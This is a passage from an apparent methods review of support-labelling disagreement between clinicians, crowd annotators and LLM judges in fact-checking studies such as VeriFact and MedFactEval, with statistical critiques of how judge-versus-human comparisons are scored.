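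Errors in the reference labels limit a judge's score. If TREC's single assessors chose the wrong label for 20% of pairs, even a perfect judge would score only 80%. The majority votes in the two medical studies contain fewer errors, so some of GPT-4o's apparent disadvantage may come from the labels.

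## Finding out why the negative labels draw disagreement

Even careful raters get low agreement figures on rare labels, but rarity did not explain about 13 points of the disagreement over Not Supported in VeriFact. At least six other causes could contribute, and they need different remedies. For example, a better search would not resolve a disagreement between two doctors about what a note implies.

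### Absence is harder to establish than support

One passage can be enough to show that a record supports a claim, but showing that support is absent requires searching the whole record, and the VeriFact judge is given only the statements its search retrieves. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the clinicians' reference labels as Chung and colleagues increased the number of retrieved statements, with the two negative labels counted as one. The statements are drawn from the whole record, reranked and listed in date order.

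| Statements retrieved | Model-written, simple claims | Model-written, sentences | Human-written, simple claims | Human-written, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 83.7% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| 25 | 86.0% | 91.7% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| 50 | 89.3% | 92.1% | 79.0% | 76.7% |

Agreement rises by 17 points on simple claims from model-written text but hardly changes on sentences from human-written text. The model wrote its summaries from these notes, so nearly every claim has evidence somewhere in them. A judge given only five statements often rejects a claim because the search missed that evidence, and providing more statements corrects many of these rejections. A doctor, however, may have written about something the notes never recorded, and that claim stays unsupported however many statements the judge reads.

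More retrieval helps only where the evidence exists, but this can't fully explain the flat last column, because simple claims from the same doctors' text gain almost eight points. A judge with too little evidence rejects too many claims, and in a text with many unsupported claims, many of those rejections happen to be right. The 76.5% in the first row therefore probably includes many rejections that were correct even though the judge made them only for lack of evidence. With more retrieval, the judge finds real support for some sentences, but it may also accept others because of loosely related statements. The published percentages don't show how much these two effects cancel out.

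Human annotators have the same difficulty. Thorne and colleagues defined FEVER's NotEnoughInfo label over all of Wikipedia, but advised annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim. By default, the screen showed only the introductions of the main page and the pages linked from it. So in practice, the label means a short search found nothing. In *AmbiFC* (2021), crowd workers judged claims against sections of Wikipedia pages. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 for introductions and lower for later sections, where relevant information is sparser.

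A judge can also report that evidence is missing when the search has found it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict. The claims came from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and *AVeriTeC* (2023), a data set of real-world claims from fact-checking organizations. At first, the judge searched only small collections of the annotators' evidence. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had settled, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

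The judge abstained on 15 of the 33. It reached a verdict on each of the other 18, but the software changed it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's written reasoning refuted the claim but its verdict field read "supported", and a consistency rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Pavlíček and colleagues then had the same judge search full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from those that annotators had labelled as lacking enough information. The judge may have wrongly treated related passages as evidence, in which case it needs correcting. It may also have found real evidence that the annotators missed in their two or three minutes, which would mean the reference labels need correcting.

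Researchers can look for missed evidence in their own data by running the judge at several search depths and examining the claims that change from a negative label to Supported. If the source is short enough for a model to read whole, as a mid-sized VeriFact record is, they can skip the search. They should also save each verdict before any software rule changes it.

The best check for annotators is to have everyone who chooses Supported mark the passage that supports the claim, then show that passage to those who chose a negative label. Annotators who change their minds had missed the passage, while those who keep their label dispute what it implies.

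### Mistaking silence for contradiction

Raters sometimes confuse a source that doesn't address a claim with one that contradicts it. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, then checked claims from samples of these articles against Wikipedia and selected websites, labeling each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The prompt included the rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, along with three worked examples. In one, the source says only that a school is in Paris and offers art programs, so the claim that the school was founded in 1920 is "insufficient".

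As a second safeguard, the software changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention" or "not specified". This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts, so the judge sometimes broke the rule even when given the examples. The figure is a lower bound because the software misses explanations that use other words. Saeed and Razniewski don't report results without the rule, so its benefit is unknown.

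A human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label. The annotator agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. The annotator's own totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. These figures can't all be right, since 81.8% of 33 is 27, more than the annotator's total of 24 refuted. The annotator rejected six of the judge's "refuted" verdicts according to the agreement rate, or at least nine according to the totals. In a smaller sample based on other websites, the annotator confirmed seven of ten "refuted" verdicts.

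"Refuted" was the least reliable verdict in both samples. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to disputes over whether the evidence contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it. This explanation fits the rise in "insufficient" from 33 to 38, but "supported" also rose, so these disputes may not be the only problem. The annotator could see the judge's verdicts, which probably raised agreement.

The same software rule would have caught VeriFact's error on the cardiomyopathy claim, but it would also make some of VeriFact's correct labels wrong. VeriFact's Not Supported label includes partial support, so a good explanation for that label may well be that the record confirms one half of a claim and does not mention the other.

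People also find it difficult to tell a contradicted claim from one with too little evidence. In an example from *HoVer* (2020), the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director, and the source mentions a 2010 film by an English director. The right label is "not enough information", because Bale could have made another film that year, even though the source seems to contradict the claim. When another annotator relabelled 100 of the data set's claims, only 63% of the labels matched the original majority label.

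An omission does count against a claim if the source is complete on the point. The instructions in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allow a negative answer only when the evidence is complete "for the exact scope of the question". If a hospital's discharge list covers every drug a patient went home with and omits aspirin, it contradicts the claim that the patient went home on aspirin. It doesn't show whether the patient took aspirin during the stay. A labelling guide could name the parts of a record that raters should treat as complete, such as allergy lists.

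A simple test for this error is to take a claim that the source clearly contradicts, delete the contradicting sentence from the source, and ask for a new label. The correct label changes from Not Supported to Not Addressed, so a rater who still chooses Not Supported is treating missing information as contradiction.

The text left after the deletion should still be about the same subject, because unrelated text makes the test too easy. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a small classifier on examples in which a placeholder stood in for missing evidence. It recognized every new placeholder, but none of the 54 cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient, and it labelled most of those "supported". By contrast, a prompted 7-billion-parameter model handled these cases well until the researchers trained it on placeholders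 too.

Edited pairs also need a human check. Qiu and colleagues had people review 250 pairs meant to have insufficient evidence, and 10.8% turned out to be supported, refuted, ambiguous or otherwise invalid.

### Disagreeing about how much inference counts

Two raters can read the same passage, understand it the same way and still choose different labels, because one accepts an inference and the other wants an explicit statement. The experts who labelled CIViC-Fact disagreed mostly in this way. In *AmbiFC*, 20,366 disagreements were between "supported" and "neutral", 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", and only 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". Raters disagreed more often about whether the evidence was enough than about whether it supported or refuted the claim, although "neutral" is a common label and would appear in many disputes anyway.

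VeriFact gave its judge and its clinicians different guidance on this point. One example in the judge's prompt concerns hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The patient's value is 6.8%, the claim is that she has poorly controlled diabetes, and the prompt's answer is Not Supported because 6.8% is "within normal range". That reason is wrong, since doctors diagnose diabetes from 6.5%, but the label is right because 6.8% is good control for someone who has the disease. Like the prompt's ejection fraction example, this example teaches the judge to interpret values using medical knowledge. The clinicians' screen displayed only the requirement that the record fully support a claim, so a clinician who wanted a note about the patient's diabetes control could have chosen Not Addressed.

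In the TREC study, raters differed widely on the same text. For the follow-up by Thakur and colleagues, one person relabelled 537 disputed pairs and chose Full Support for 50% of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had each chosen Partial Support for about half, and the original assessors had chosen No Support for 47%. On the topics that assessors had labelled from scratch, the relabeller agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed pairs and with the assessor on 31%. On the remaining 18%, the relabeller must have chosen the label that neither had used.

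All of them read the same short passages, so a failed search can't explain the spread in their labels. But these are only the disputed pairs, and some of the assessors' No Support labels came from careless reading, so differences in inference don't explain all of it.

Judges also differ from one another in how much evidence they require, and larger ones don't necessarily agree more with people. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models identical evidence for 300 claims. A 9-billion-parameter model matched the reference verdict on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family matched it on 156. The larger judges in the study abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they gave a verdict.

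To measure this cause, researchers can ask raters to mark each supported claim as stated outright or inferred. If agreement is high on the first kind and low on the second, the guidelines need a rule about inference, preferably with examples of how to label borderline cases. Collecting reasons for a few undisputed claims also helps, because, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out, annotators can choose the same label while interpreting the text differently.

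### Claims with several verdicts, or none

The first sentence of the summary about the man with the bile duct infection gives his age and sex, his diagnosis, three symptoms and four earlier illnesses. VeriFact splits the sentence into nine simple claims. The judge labelled seven Supported, the one about cardiomyopathy Not Supported and the one about vomiting Not Addressed. The sentence as a whole should be labelled Not Supported, because the record backs only part of it. An annotator who overlooked the cardiomyopathy and the vomiting would choose Supported, and one who focused mainly on the vomiting might choose Not Addressed.

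Instructions, questions, fragments and vague statements have no correct label, so Chung and colleagues counted them as invalid. One of their prompts gives the example "Found to be supratherapeutic", which means that the level of some drug was too high but doesn't name the drug. A language model made the first pass, and a clinician reviewed the results. They found that 19.8% of the sentences from human-written text were invalid, compared with 0.4% of the simple claims extracted from the same text.

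The 19.8% doesn't include sentences just for containing several claims, since those passed if at least one claim was valid. Sentences whose claims receive different verdicts are therefore an additional problem.

Invalid sentences can't be the main reason clinicians agreed less on human-written text. On extracted claims, which were almost never invalid, they still agreed 15 points less often when a doctor had written the text. Extraction may hide vagueness, because a model that has to turn a fragment into a complete sentence may guess what the doctor meant, and the annotators then label the guess.

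Some of the vagueness wouldn't occur in an ordinary hospital record, because it comes from the placeholders that this archive substitutes for names and dates to protect patients. Chung and colleagues report that the placeholders sometimes obscured the meaning and led to badly extracted claims and wrong labels.

Researchers can test whether compound claims cause the disagreement by splitting the disputed sentences and having the same annotators label the parts. If the annotators agree on the parts, the dispute came from combining several verdicts into one. A judge can also label the parts separately, and a prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) has it mark each one as supported, refuted, insufficient or mixed before it gives an overall verdict.

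An extra label is enough to identify vague claims. *AVeriTeC* adds "Claim Too Vague" in the last round of resolving disputes and gives "Ohio is the best state" as an example. A box for marking uncertainty also helps to find them. In *VeriTrail* (2025), where annotators compared claims with much longer texts, agreement was lower on claims they had marked as uncertain. Some of the disagreements there came from mistakes, and others from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence.

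### Authors who knew more than the source

The archive used in VeriFact contains mainly intensive care notes and reports from radiology and cardiology, so it lacks much of what the doctors knew when they wrote their summaries. For example, a summary could correctly state that a patient was walking again on an ordinary ward, but the clinicians checking it would find nothing in the record to confirm that.

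This increases the number of claims that lack full support, including the especially hard ones that the record covers only in part, but it doesn't make any individual claim harder to label. It also explains why the judge's agreement on the doctors' text levels off at about 79% however much evidence the search returns. Chung and colleagues expect a similar effect when a doctor edits a model's draft, because the doctor may add facts that the record lacks. A judge tested only on unedited drafts may therefore do worse in daily use.

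The doctors' summaries are also about twice as long as the others (a median of 334 words against 164) and written in a more compressed style. So the comparison can't show how much of the lower agreement comes from what the doctors knew and how much from how they wrote.

A hospital with complete records could separate these explanations by having clinicians label the same claims twice, first against the intensive care notes alone and then against the complete records. Claims that change from Not Addressed to Supported depended on information outside the intensive care notes.

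Doctors who never met the patients could also write summaries from the archive alone. If clinicians agree on these about as often as on model-written text, the original authors' extra knowledge caused the disagreement. If agreement stays low, the doctors' way of writing is the more likely reason.

### Outside knowledge and overlooked text

Assessors missed statements even in the TREC passages, which take less than a minute to read. One answer said that Taylor Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage states this almost word for word, but the assessor chose No Support. Thakur and colleagues found other cases where assessors overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage.

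Assessors also made the opposite mistake. Another answer said that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after her breakup with Conor Kennedy. The passage mentions Kennedy but not Styles or the breakup, but the assessor still chose Full Support, possibly relying on memory.

GPT-4o was right in both cases. But besides treating a shared theme as partial support, it confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, which made it more likely to choose Full Support. Thakur and colleagues give no counts for these errors, so it's unclear which are common.

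Models can rely on memory as well. In their comparison of model sizes, Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The judges, and a procedure that combined several models, still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may be true, because a model can remember a well-known claim, but the passages gave no grounds for them. This risk is smaller with private medical records, since neither a model nor an outside doctor is likely to remember the patient. Both still bring general medical knowledge to the record, and whether they may use it is again a question about inference.

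A judge may also have no way to check what it has to assess. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested this with answers about rare neuromuscular diseases. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers without sources, with source texts that had no reference numbers, or with a database that links each fact to a record in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Only the third kind of answer had references that a reader could trace. Three model judges rated how verifiable the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.34, 4.58 and 4.59, almost the same for all three kinds. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 means chance level, was −0.09.

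The judges then rated the answers again, using an audit that listed which references existed in PubMed and what they were about. The averages changed to 1.38, 1.43 and 4.65, and alpha rose to 0.89. The high alpha mostly shows that the judges could read the audit, which nearly gave them the answer.

The audit didn't clearly bring the judges' ratings closer to the clinicians'. Over 72 answers, the correlation between the judges' ratings and those of two neurologists was 0.30 without the audit and 0.25 with it. When the audited ratings were compared with those of a different pair of neurologists, on fewer answers, the correlation was 0.73. The judges were rating verifiability rather than support, but a support judge that receives a citation without the cited text would have the same problem.

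Giving a judge an incomplete record can make it perform worse than giving it none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had to decide whether a cited document was still in force, using a record of replaced documents. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone, usually without comment. They had treated a missing entry as evidence that the document had not been replaced. When the researchers labelled the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges returned most of the way to their results from the texts alone, including the false alarms.

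Two kinds of test items can detect these errors in people and models. One pairs a claim with an unrelated passage, so a label of Supported must come from outside knowledge or inattention. The other takes a claim almost word for word from the middle or end of the passage, so any negative label means the rater missed it. A few dozen of each, mixed with the ordinary claims, would give a rough error rate for every rater.

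### Shared causes and separate ones

Human annotators and language-model judges both have trouble with compound claims, vague claims, claims whose authors knew things the source doesn't state, and unclear rules about inference. Because these problems lie in the claims and the guidelines, switching to a new judge will not remove them. They also make the reference labels less reliable.

Retrieval limits and software rules that overturn verdicts affect only the judge, while tiredness and the limits of keyword search affect only the annotators. Judges and annotators both overlook text and use outside knowledge, but not necessarily on the same claims. In the TREC examples, GPT-4o was often right where the assessor had slipped, and vice versa. The evidence on how people distinguish a source's silence from contradiction is weaker than the evidence on how judges do. *HoVer* shows that people disagree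 over that distinction, but its example involves a misleading detail, not silence.

Several possible causes of disagreement can't be separated in VeriFact. The clinicians didn't mark the passages they relied on, so when one chose Supported and another chose Not Addressed, it's unclear whether the second missed a note or read it more strictly. Disputes over the two negative labels could come from their overlapping definitions or from mistaking missing information for a contradiction.

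The clinicians' additional disagreement is more likely to come from the wording of the labels and the rules about inference than from failing to find the right note. Missed notes should mostly turn Supported into Not Addressed, but the unexplained gap is in the figures for Not Supported. To choose that label, a rater must decide whether related evidence contradicts a claim, supports part of it or has no bearing on it.

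## Testing whether the judge is as good as a human annotator

In the abstract of the VeriFact preprint, Chung and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the clinicians' reference labels on up to 92.7% of claims, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. They say this suggests that the system "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check a text against a patient's record. In the results section, they conclude only that the judge performs as well as individual clinicians. According to HLTH, the journal version repeats the comparison with a slightly higher score for the judge.

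### Different claims and a different yardstick

The judge's 92.7% is for whole sentences from model-written text, but the clinicians' 88.5% is for simple claims. On sentences, the clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time, so the judge's lead is eight points rather than four. On simple claims, the judge scored 88.8%, a lead of only 0.3 points.

Even these pairs of figures don't compare like with like, because each clinician's label was compared with another clinician's label, while the judge's was compared with a majority vote. A vote is less noisy than one person. Suppose that annotators label claims with two labels, are each right 94% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

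0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%

A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 = 99.0%

A fourth annotator, no better than the others, agrees with that majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.94 × 0.990 + 0.06 × 0.010 = 93.1%

The fourth annotator's score rises by more than four points only because the standard of comparison changed. A judge exactly as good as these annotators would also score 93.1%, and a researcher who compared that with 88.7% would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than the annotators.

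The effect also appears in real data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders per text. Using the human majority vote as the reference instead of the individual coders raised Krippendorff's alpha between models and people by 0.08 on average, although the models' labels did not change.

The gain is smaller if the mistakes cluster on hard claims. In the extreme case, the annotators are always right on most claims and choose at random on the rest. The majority of random labels is also random, so on those claims a fourth annotator agrees with the majority no more often than with one person. A clinician's expected score against the vote of three others therefore lies between the rate at which two clinicians agree and the score expected if mistakes were independent. The table gives this range for VeriFact, using a rough extension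 to three labels that assumes wrong labels are split evenly.

| | Two clinicians with each other | One clinician with the vote of three others (estimated) | Judge with the reference labels, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, simple claims | 88.5% | 88.5% to about 93% | 88.8% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 84.7% to about 91% | 92.7% |
| Human-written, simple claims | 73.3% | 73.3% to about 82% | 64.9% |
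| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.6% to about 76% | 66.8% |

The judge is above the range for one of the four kinds of claim, below it for another, and at the bottom of it for the other two. At the bottom of the range, the judge would be as good as a clinician only if nearly all the clinicians' disagreements came from guessing on hard claims.

The one favourable result, on sentences from model-written text, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may reflect a preference for the most common label more than skill at checking records. The clinicians' agreement and AC1 on these sentences imply that they labelled at least about 85% of them Supported. A program that always answered "Supported" would therefore match a clinician about as often as another clinician does, or more often. It would probably score above 90% against the majority vote, close to the judge's score.

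### A fair test with the released labels

A fair test leaves out one clinician at a time and scores both that clinician and the judge against the other clinicians who labelled the same claims. In VeriFact, three clinicians labelled each claim, so two remain, and they may disagree. When they do, giving half credit for matching one of them is better than dropping the claim, because dropping such claims would remove the hard cases.

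With half credit, the clinicians' average score equals their agreement with one another. Chung and colleagues have published that figure, but not how often the judge agrees with individual clinicians. If all mistakes were independent, the judge's agreement would be about 85% on simple claims from model-written text, against 88.5% for the clinicians, and about 87% on sentences, against 84.7%. Like the table, these estimates put the clinicians ahead on the simple claims and the judge ahead on the sentences. Anyone with access to the individual labels in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* can calculate the actual figures.

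The result would be more convincing if researchers chose the configuration on half of the patients and ran the test on the other half, because the published scores are the best from many configurations scored on the same labels. It would also help to repeat the test for each label. For Not Supported, the useful comparison is between how often the judge and the left-out clinician choose that label when the other two clinicians both did. The clinicians seldom agreed on Not Supported, so a judge could match them on this measure and still miss many of these claims.

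### MedFactEval's comparison with seven physicians

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* comes much closer to a fair test. Senior physicians chose three key facts about each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Two systems, one built on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-R1, then wrote a summary for every patient. Seven physicians judged whether each summary contained each of its three facts, which gives 90 decisions per system, and their majority vote was the reference. The judge was a jury of ten language models that also decided by majority vote.

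The researchers left each physician out of the vote in turn, scored that physician against the other six, and averaged the seven results. On the GPT-4o summaries, the physicians' average kappa was 0.67 and the jury's was 0.81.

The jury, however, is scored against the vote of all seven physicians, which is slightly less noisy than a vote of six. If physicians are right 85% of the time, err independently, and find facts present and absent equally often, the seventh vote adds about two points (0.02) to the jury's kappa. That is small compared with the gap of about 15 points, but scoring the jury against the same six physicians each time would have removed this advantage.

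The jury is formally "non-inferior" to a single physician, meaning that the data rule out its being worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance, here 10 points of kappa. The GPT-4o result passes this test clearly, with a difference of 15 points in the jury's favour (95% confidence interval −1 to 29). Since the interval includes zero, the result doesn't establish that the jury is better.

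The DeepSeek-R1 result is less secure. The jury led by two points, about as much as the seventh vote might add, and the 95% interval runs from −11 to 15, so its lower end is beyond the margin of −10. The researchers report a P value below 0.001, but an interval that wide implies a one-sided P value of roughly 0.035. This would pass at the 5% level but fail at the 2.5% level, which is the one that corresponds to a 95% interval.

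The jury's result doesn't apply to a single model, because the jury agreed with the physicians substantially more than any of its members did. Voting reduces noise among models, as it does among people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a majority vote across models raised alpha with individual coders by 0.07 on average. In MedFactEval, a jury of three models also met the margin, so a hospital may not need all ten.

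### Placing the model among the human raters

Majority votes can be avoided altogether by comparing individuals with individuals. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues had three people score each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, then calculated Cohen's kappa between each model and each person. They compared the model's average with the three kappas between the people:

z = (model's average kappa − people's average kappa) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

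A model with a z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like". Of the 54 models, 23 were in this range. Another four were above it, and Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent".

The standard deviation in this formula comes from only three kappas, and each annotator contributes to two of them. Using the standard deviation also makes the test easier to pass when annotators differ more among themselves. If one careless annotator lowered two of the kappas, the standard deviation would grow and more models would count as human-like.

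The human average is uncertain too. Han and colleagues give it as 0.801, but a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04, which implies an average of about 0.78 in that comparison. At least 15 of the 27 models that passed as "human-like" have a kappa below 0.801, which means they agree with people slightly less than people agree with one another, though they may be close enough for most purposes.

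Passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. Llama 3.1 70B passed with a kappa of 0.798 when it compared answers with reference answers. A compressed version of the same model was the judge in VeriFact, where it had to search patients' records, and it did worse than the clinicians on simple claims from the doctors' text. Comparing an answer with a reference answer is a shorter and clearer task than searching a patient's record.

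Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The steps for support labels are:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each claim, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the judge's label, and the share who chose the left-out annotator's label.
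2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's count, as a proportion of claims, falls short of the annotator's by less than an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a person costs more than a model.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

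Suppose that on 100 claims the judge and the left-out annotator tie on 85, the judge does better on six and the annotator does better on nine. The judge does at least as well as the annotator on a proportion of 0.91 of the claims, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 0.94, so the judge's observed shortfall is 0.03. With an ε of 0.1, the judge succeeds against this annotator, despite doing slightly worse, because the data rule out a shortfall of 0.1 or more, with a P value of about 0.04 before the correction.

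The allowance is a problem when most claims have the same label. A typical clinician in VeriFact labelled at least 91% of the simple claims in model-written text as Supported. A program that always answers "Supported" would differ from that clinician on at most 9% of these claims. Even if the other clinicians always agreed with that clinician, the shortfall would be at most 0.09, and with enough claims the program would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, and tests on support data will usually require it.

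They tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten data sets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some prompt. This shows that a suitable judge often exists. It doesn't show how likely a particular judge is to pass, because they tried many combinations of model and prompt on each data set.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people labelled different items, as in VeriFact, where each clinician saw only 12 of the 100 patients. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one of the human labels with the model's. If agreement within the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panels, the model may replace a human annotator. About 100 items are often enough for the test, and models passed in about half the setups, depending mainly on the task. For support labels, agreement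 should be measured with kappa or alpha, since raw agreement would again favour a judge that always answers "Supported".

All these tests measure whether a judge labels like a typical annotator, so a judge loses points for avoiding a mistake that the annotators share. Somebody has to recheck the source to find out whether the judge or the annotators are right.

### Re-examining the disagreements

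Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors by giving a new annotator 537 disputed TREC pairs, 15 drawn at random from each topic. On the topics that assessors had labelled from scratch, the new annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs (kappa 0.29) and with the assessor on 31% (kappa −0.03).

Low kappas are expected in a sample of disagreements, so a kappa of −0.03 does not show that the assessors labelled at random. If two annotators each label 95% of claims correctly and there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. A third person who never makes a mistake will therefore agree with each of them on half of the disagreements. If both labels are equally common in the sample, each annotator's kappa against that person's labels is exactly zero.

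With three labels, the third person can also choose the label neither rater used, which lowers both kappas further. Even if the person sided with each rater half the time, both kappas would be only about 0.25, assuming the labels were equally common. In such a sample, one rater's kappa can be high only if the other's is low.

The difference between the two raters is more informative than either kappa. Disputed pairs made up 44% of the pairs labelled from scratch. On the rest, GPT-4o and the assessor gave the same label, so the new annotator's judgement would affect both scores equally. The 20-point gap on disputed pairs is therefore about nine points over all pairs. If the new annotator and all the undisputed labels were right, GPT-4o would have been correct on about 78% of pairs and the assessors on about 70%.

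Neither condition is likely to hold. The new annotator was much more lenient than the assessors, as GPT-4o was, and anyone who reads "support" generously would tend to side with GPT-4o. The gap is too large to be explained by which pairs happened to be chosen, but it still depends on one person's standard. Several annotators with written rules about inference would better show whether GPT-4o made fewer mistakes or applied a looser standard.

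Llama 3.1 405B, given the same prompt as GPT-4o on the same topics, reached a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The second figure largely follows from the first, because a kappa of 0.60 means that the two models matched on roughly three quarters of these pairs, and Llama could not also match the assessor on those.

GPT-4o and Llama both favoured Partial Support, and a shared preference for the middle label produces matches whatever the passages contain, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were right. If they had agreed because GPT-4o's labels were correct, a careful person should have agreed with GPT-4o about as often as Llama did, but the new annotator agreed with it only 51% of the time.

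### Errors that nobody disputes

People notice some mistakes in human labels only when a judge flags them. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers first checked each section of the answers for factual errors. They were judging truth rather than support, but the reference labels are produced in the same way. All of a section's annotators agreed in 77% of the sections with claims, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those sections.

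Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and collected 834 sections for a second review. The first annotators had disagreed on 402 of them, and only GPT-5 had found an error in 389. Medical experts confirmed an error in about 84% of the 834 sections. On average, a first annotator had marked about 17% of these confirmed errors, while GPT-5 had marked 75%. If the first annotators' unanimous labels had served as the reference, many of GPT-5's correct findings would have counted as false alarms.

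The comparison is biased towards GPT-5, since nearly half of the sections were reviewed only because GPT-5 had flagged them. The reviewers also read the annotators' and the model's comments before they finished, which may have persuaded some of them. But GPT-5 missed 173 errors that the experts confirmed, so it could not have replaced the human reviewers.

A second review finds many errors that the first missed, but the experts' labels can also be wrong. Where two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but nearly all their verdicts were "error", and alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. Separate fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, agreed with the medical experts on 73% of sections.

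Another weakness of checking only disagreements is that the judge's score can't go down. Suppose a judge and the annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer goes through the other 100 and sides with the judge on 50. The judge's score rises from 90% to 95%. The other 50 claims, where the reviewer sides with the annotators or chooses a third label, already counted against the judge, so they don't lower the score. But if the judge and the annotators were both wrong on 5% of the 900 claims they agreed on, the review misses those 45 errors, and the judge is right on only 905 claims, or 90.5%.

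Cecil and Freedman's data contain a hint of such shared errors. For some questions, they worded the prompt to introduce a factual error into the answer. In 35 sections where an error should have appeared, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 marked one. Some of these answers may have avoided the error, but nobody would have had a reason to recheck them if the prompts hadn't been designed to produce errors.

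Peerify's labels have the same gap by design, because a person decided only the claims on which the two labelling models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, disagreed. Those were about 40% of the 800 claims, so no person checked the other 60% at this stage. The later audit by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, in which two people labelled 300 claims independently of the models, could catch errors that both models had made. But the researchers don't report how many of its 29 mismatches were on claims where the models had agreed, so the error rate among the labels that no person had checked could be anywhere from zero to about 16%.

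The audit also checked only labels that the models had inferred from the discussion between authors and reviewers. When the same two models labelled the claims from the manuscript, again with a person settling their disagreements, only 175 of the 800 labels stayed the same. An author may concede a point that the manuscript doesn't settle, or dispute one that it supports, so a label can match the discussion but not the manuscript. A judge that reads only the manuscript will then lose points for correct verdicts.

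Researchers can estimate shared errors by adding a random sample of undisputed claims to the review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. In the example above, a random sample of 100 of the 900 undisputed claims would contain about five errors, enough to show that 95% is too high. If the reviewers found none, the error rate among undisputed claims could still be as high as about 3%.

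## Merging the labels into two

Many studies report a second, higher agreement figure, which they get by merging two of the support labels. Chung and colleagues did this with VeriFact's Not Supported and Not Addressed labels. The judge's best score on sentences from the doctors' summaries rose from 66.8% to 77.9%, although no verdict changed.

### Why percent agreement can't fall

Let pᵢⱼ be the share of claims to which people gave label i and the judge gave label j. With three labels, percent agreement is p₁₁ + p₂₂ + p₃₃. If labels 2 and 3 become one label, every claim on which both raters chose 2 or 3 counts as a match, so the new percent agreement is:

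p₁₁ + (p₂₂ + p₂₃ + p₃₂ + p₃₃)

Subtracting the old figure gives a gain of p₂₃ + p₃₂, which is the share of claims on which one rater chose the first merged label and the other chose the second. A share can't be negative, so merging can't lower percent agreement. The same argument works for any number of labels and for any pair of human annotators.

In the invented table of 100 claims in the first section, people and the judge agreed on 85. They chose different negative labels on another five, so merging those labels raises agreement from 85% to 90%. The size of a gain shows how often the raters confused the two labels, but the fact that there was a gain shows nothing about the judge.

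### VeriFact before and after

The table shows the judge's best result with three labels, the result from the same settings after merging, and the best result from any settings after merging.

| Text | Three labels, best | Two labels, same settings | Two labels, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, simple claims | 88.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Model-written, sentences | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
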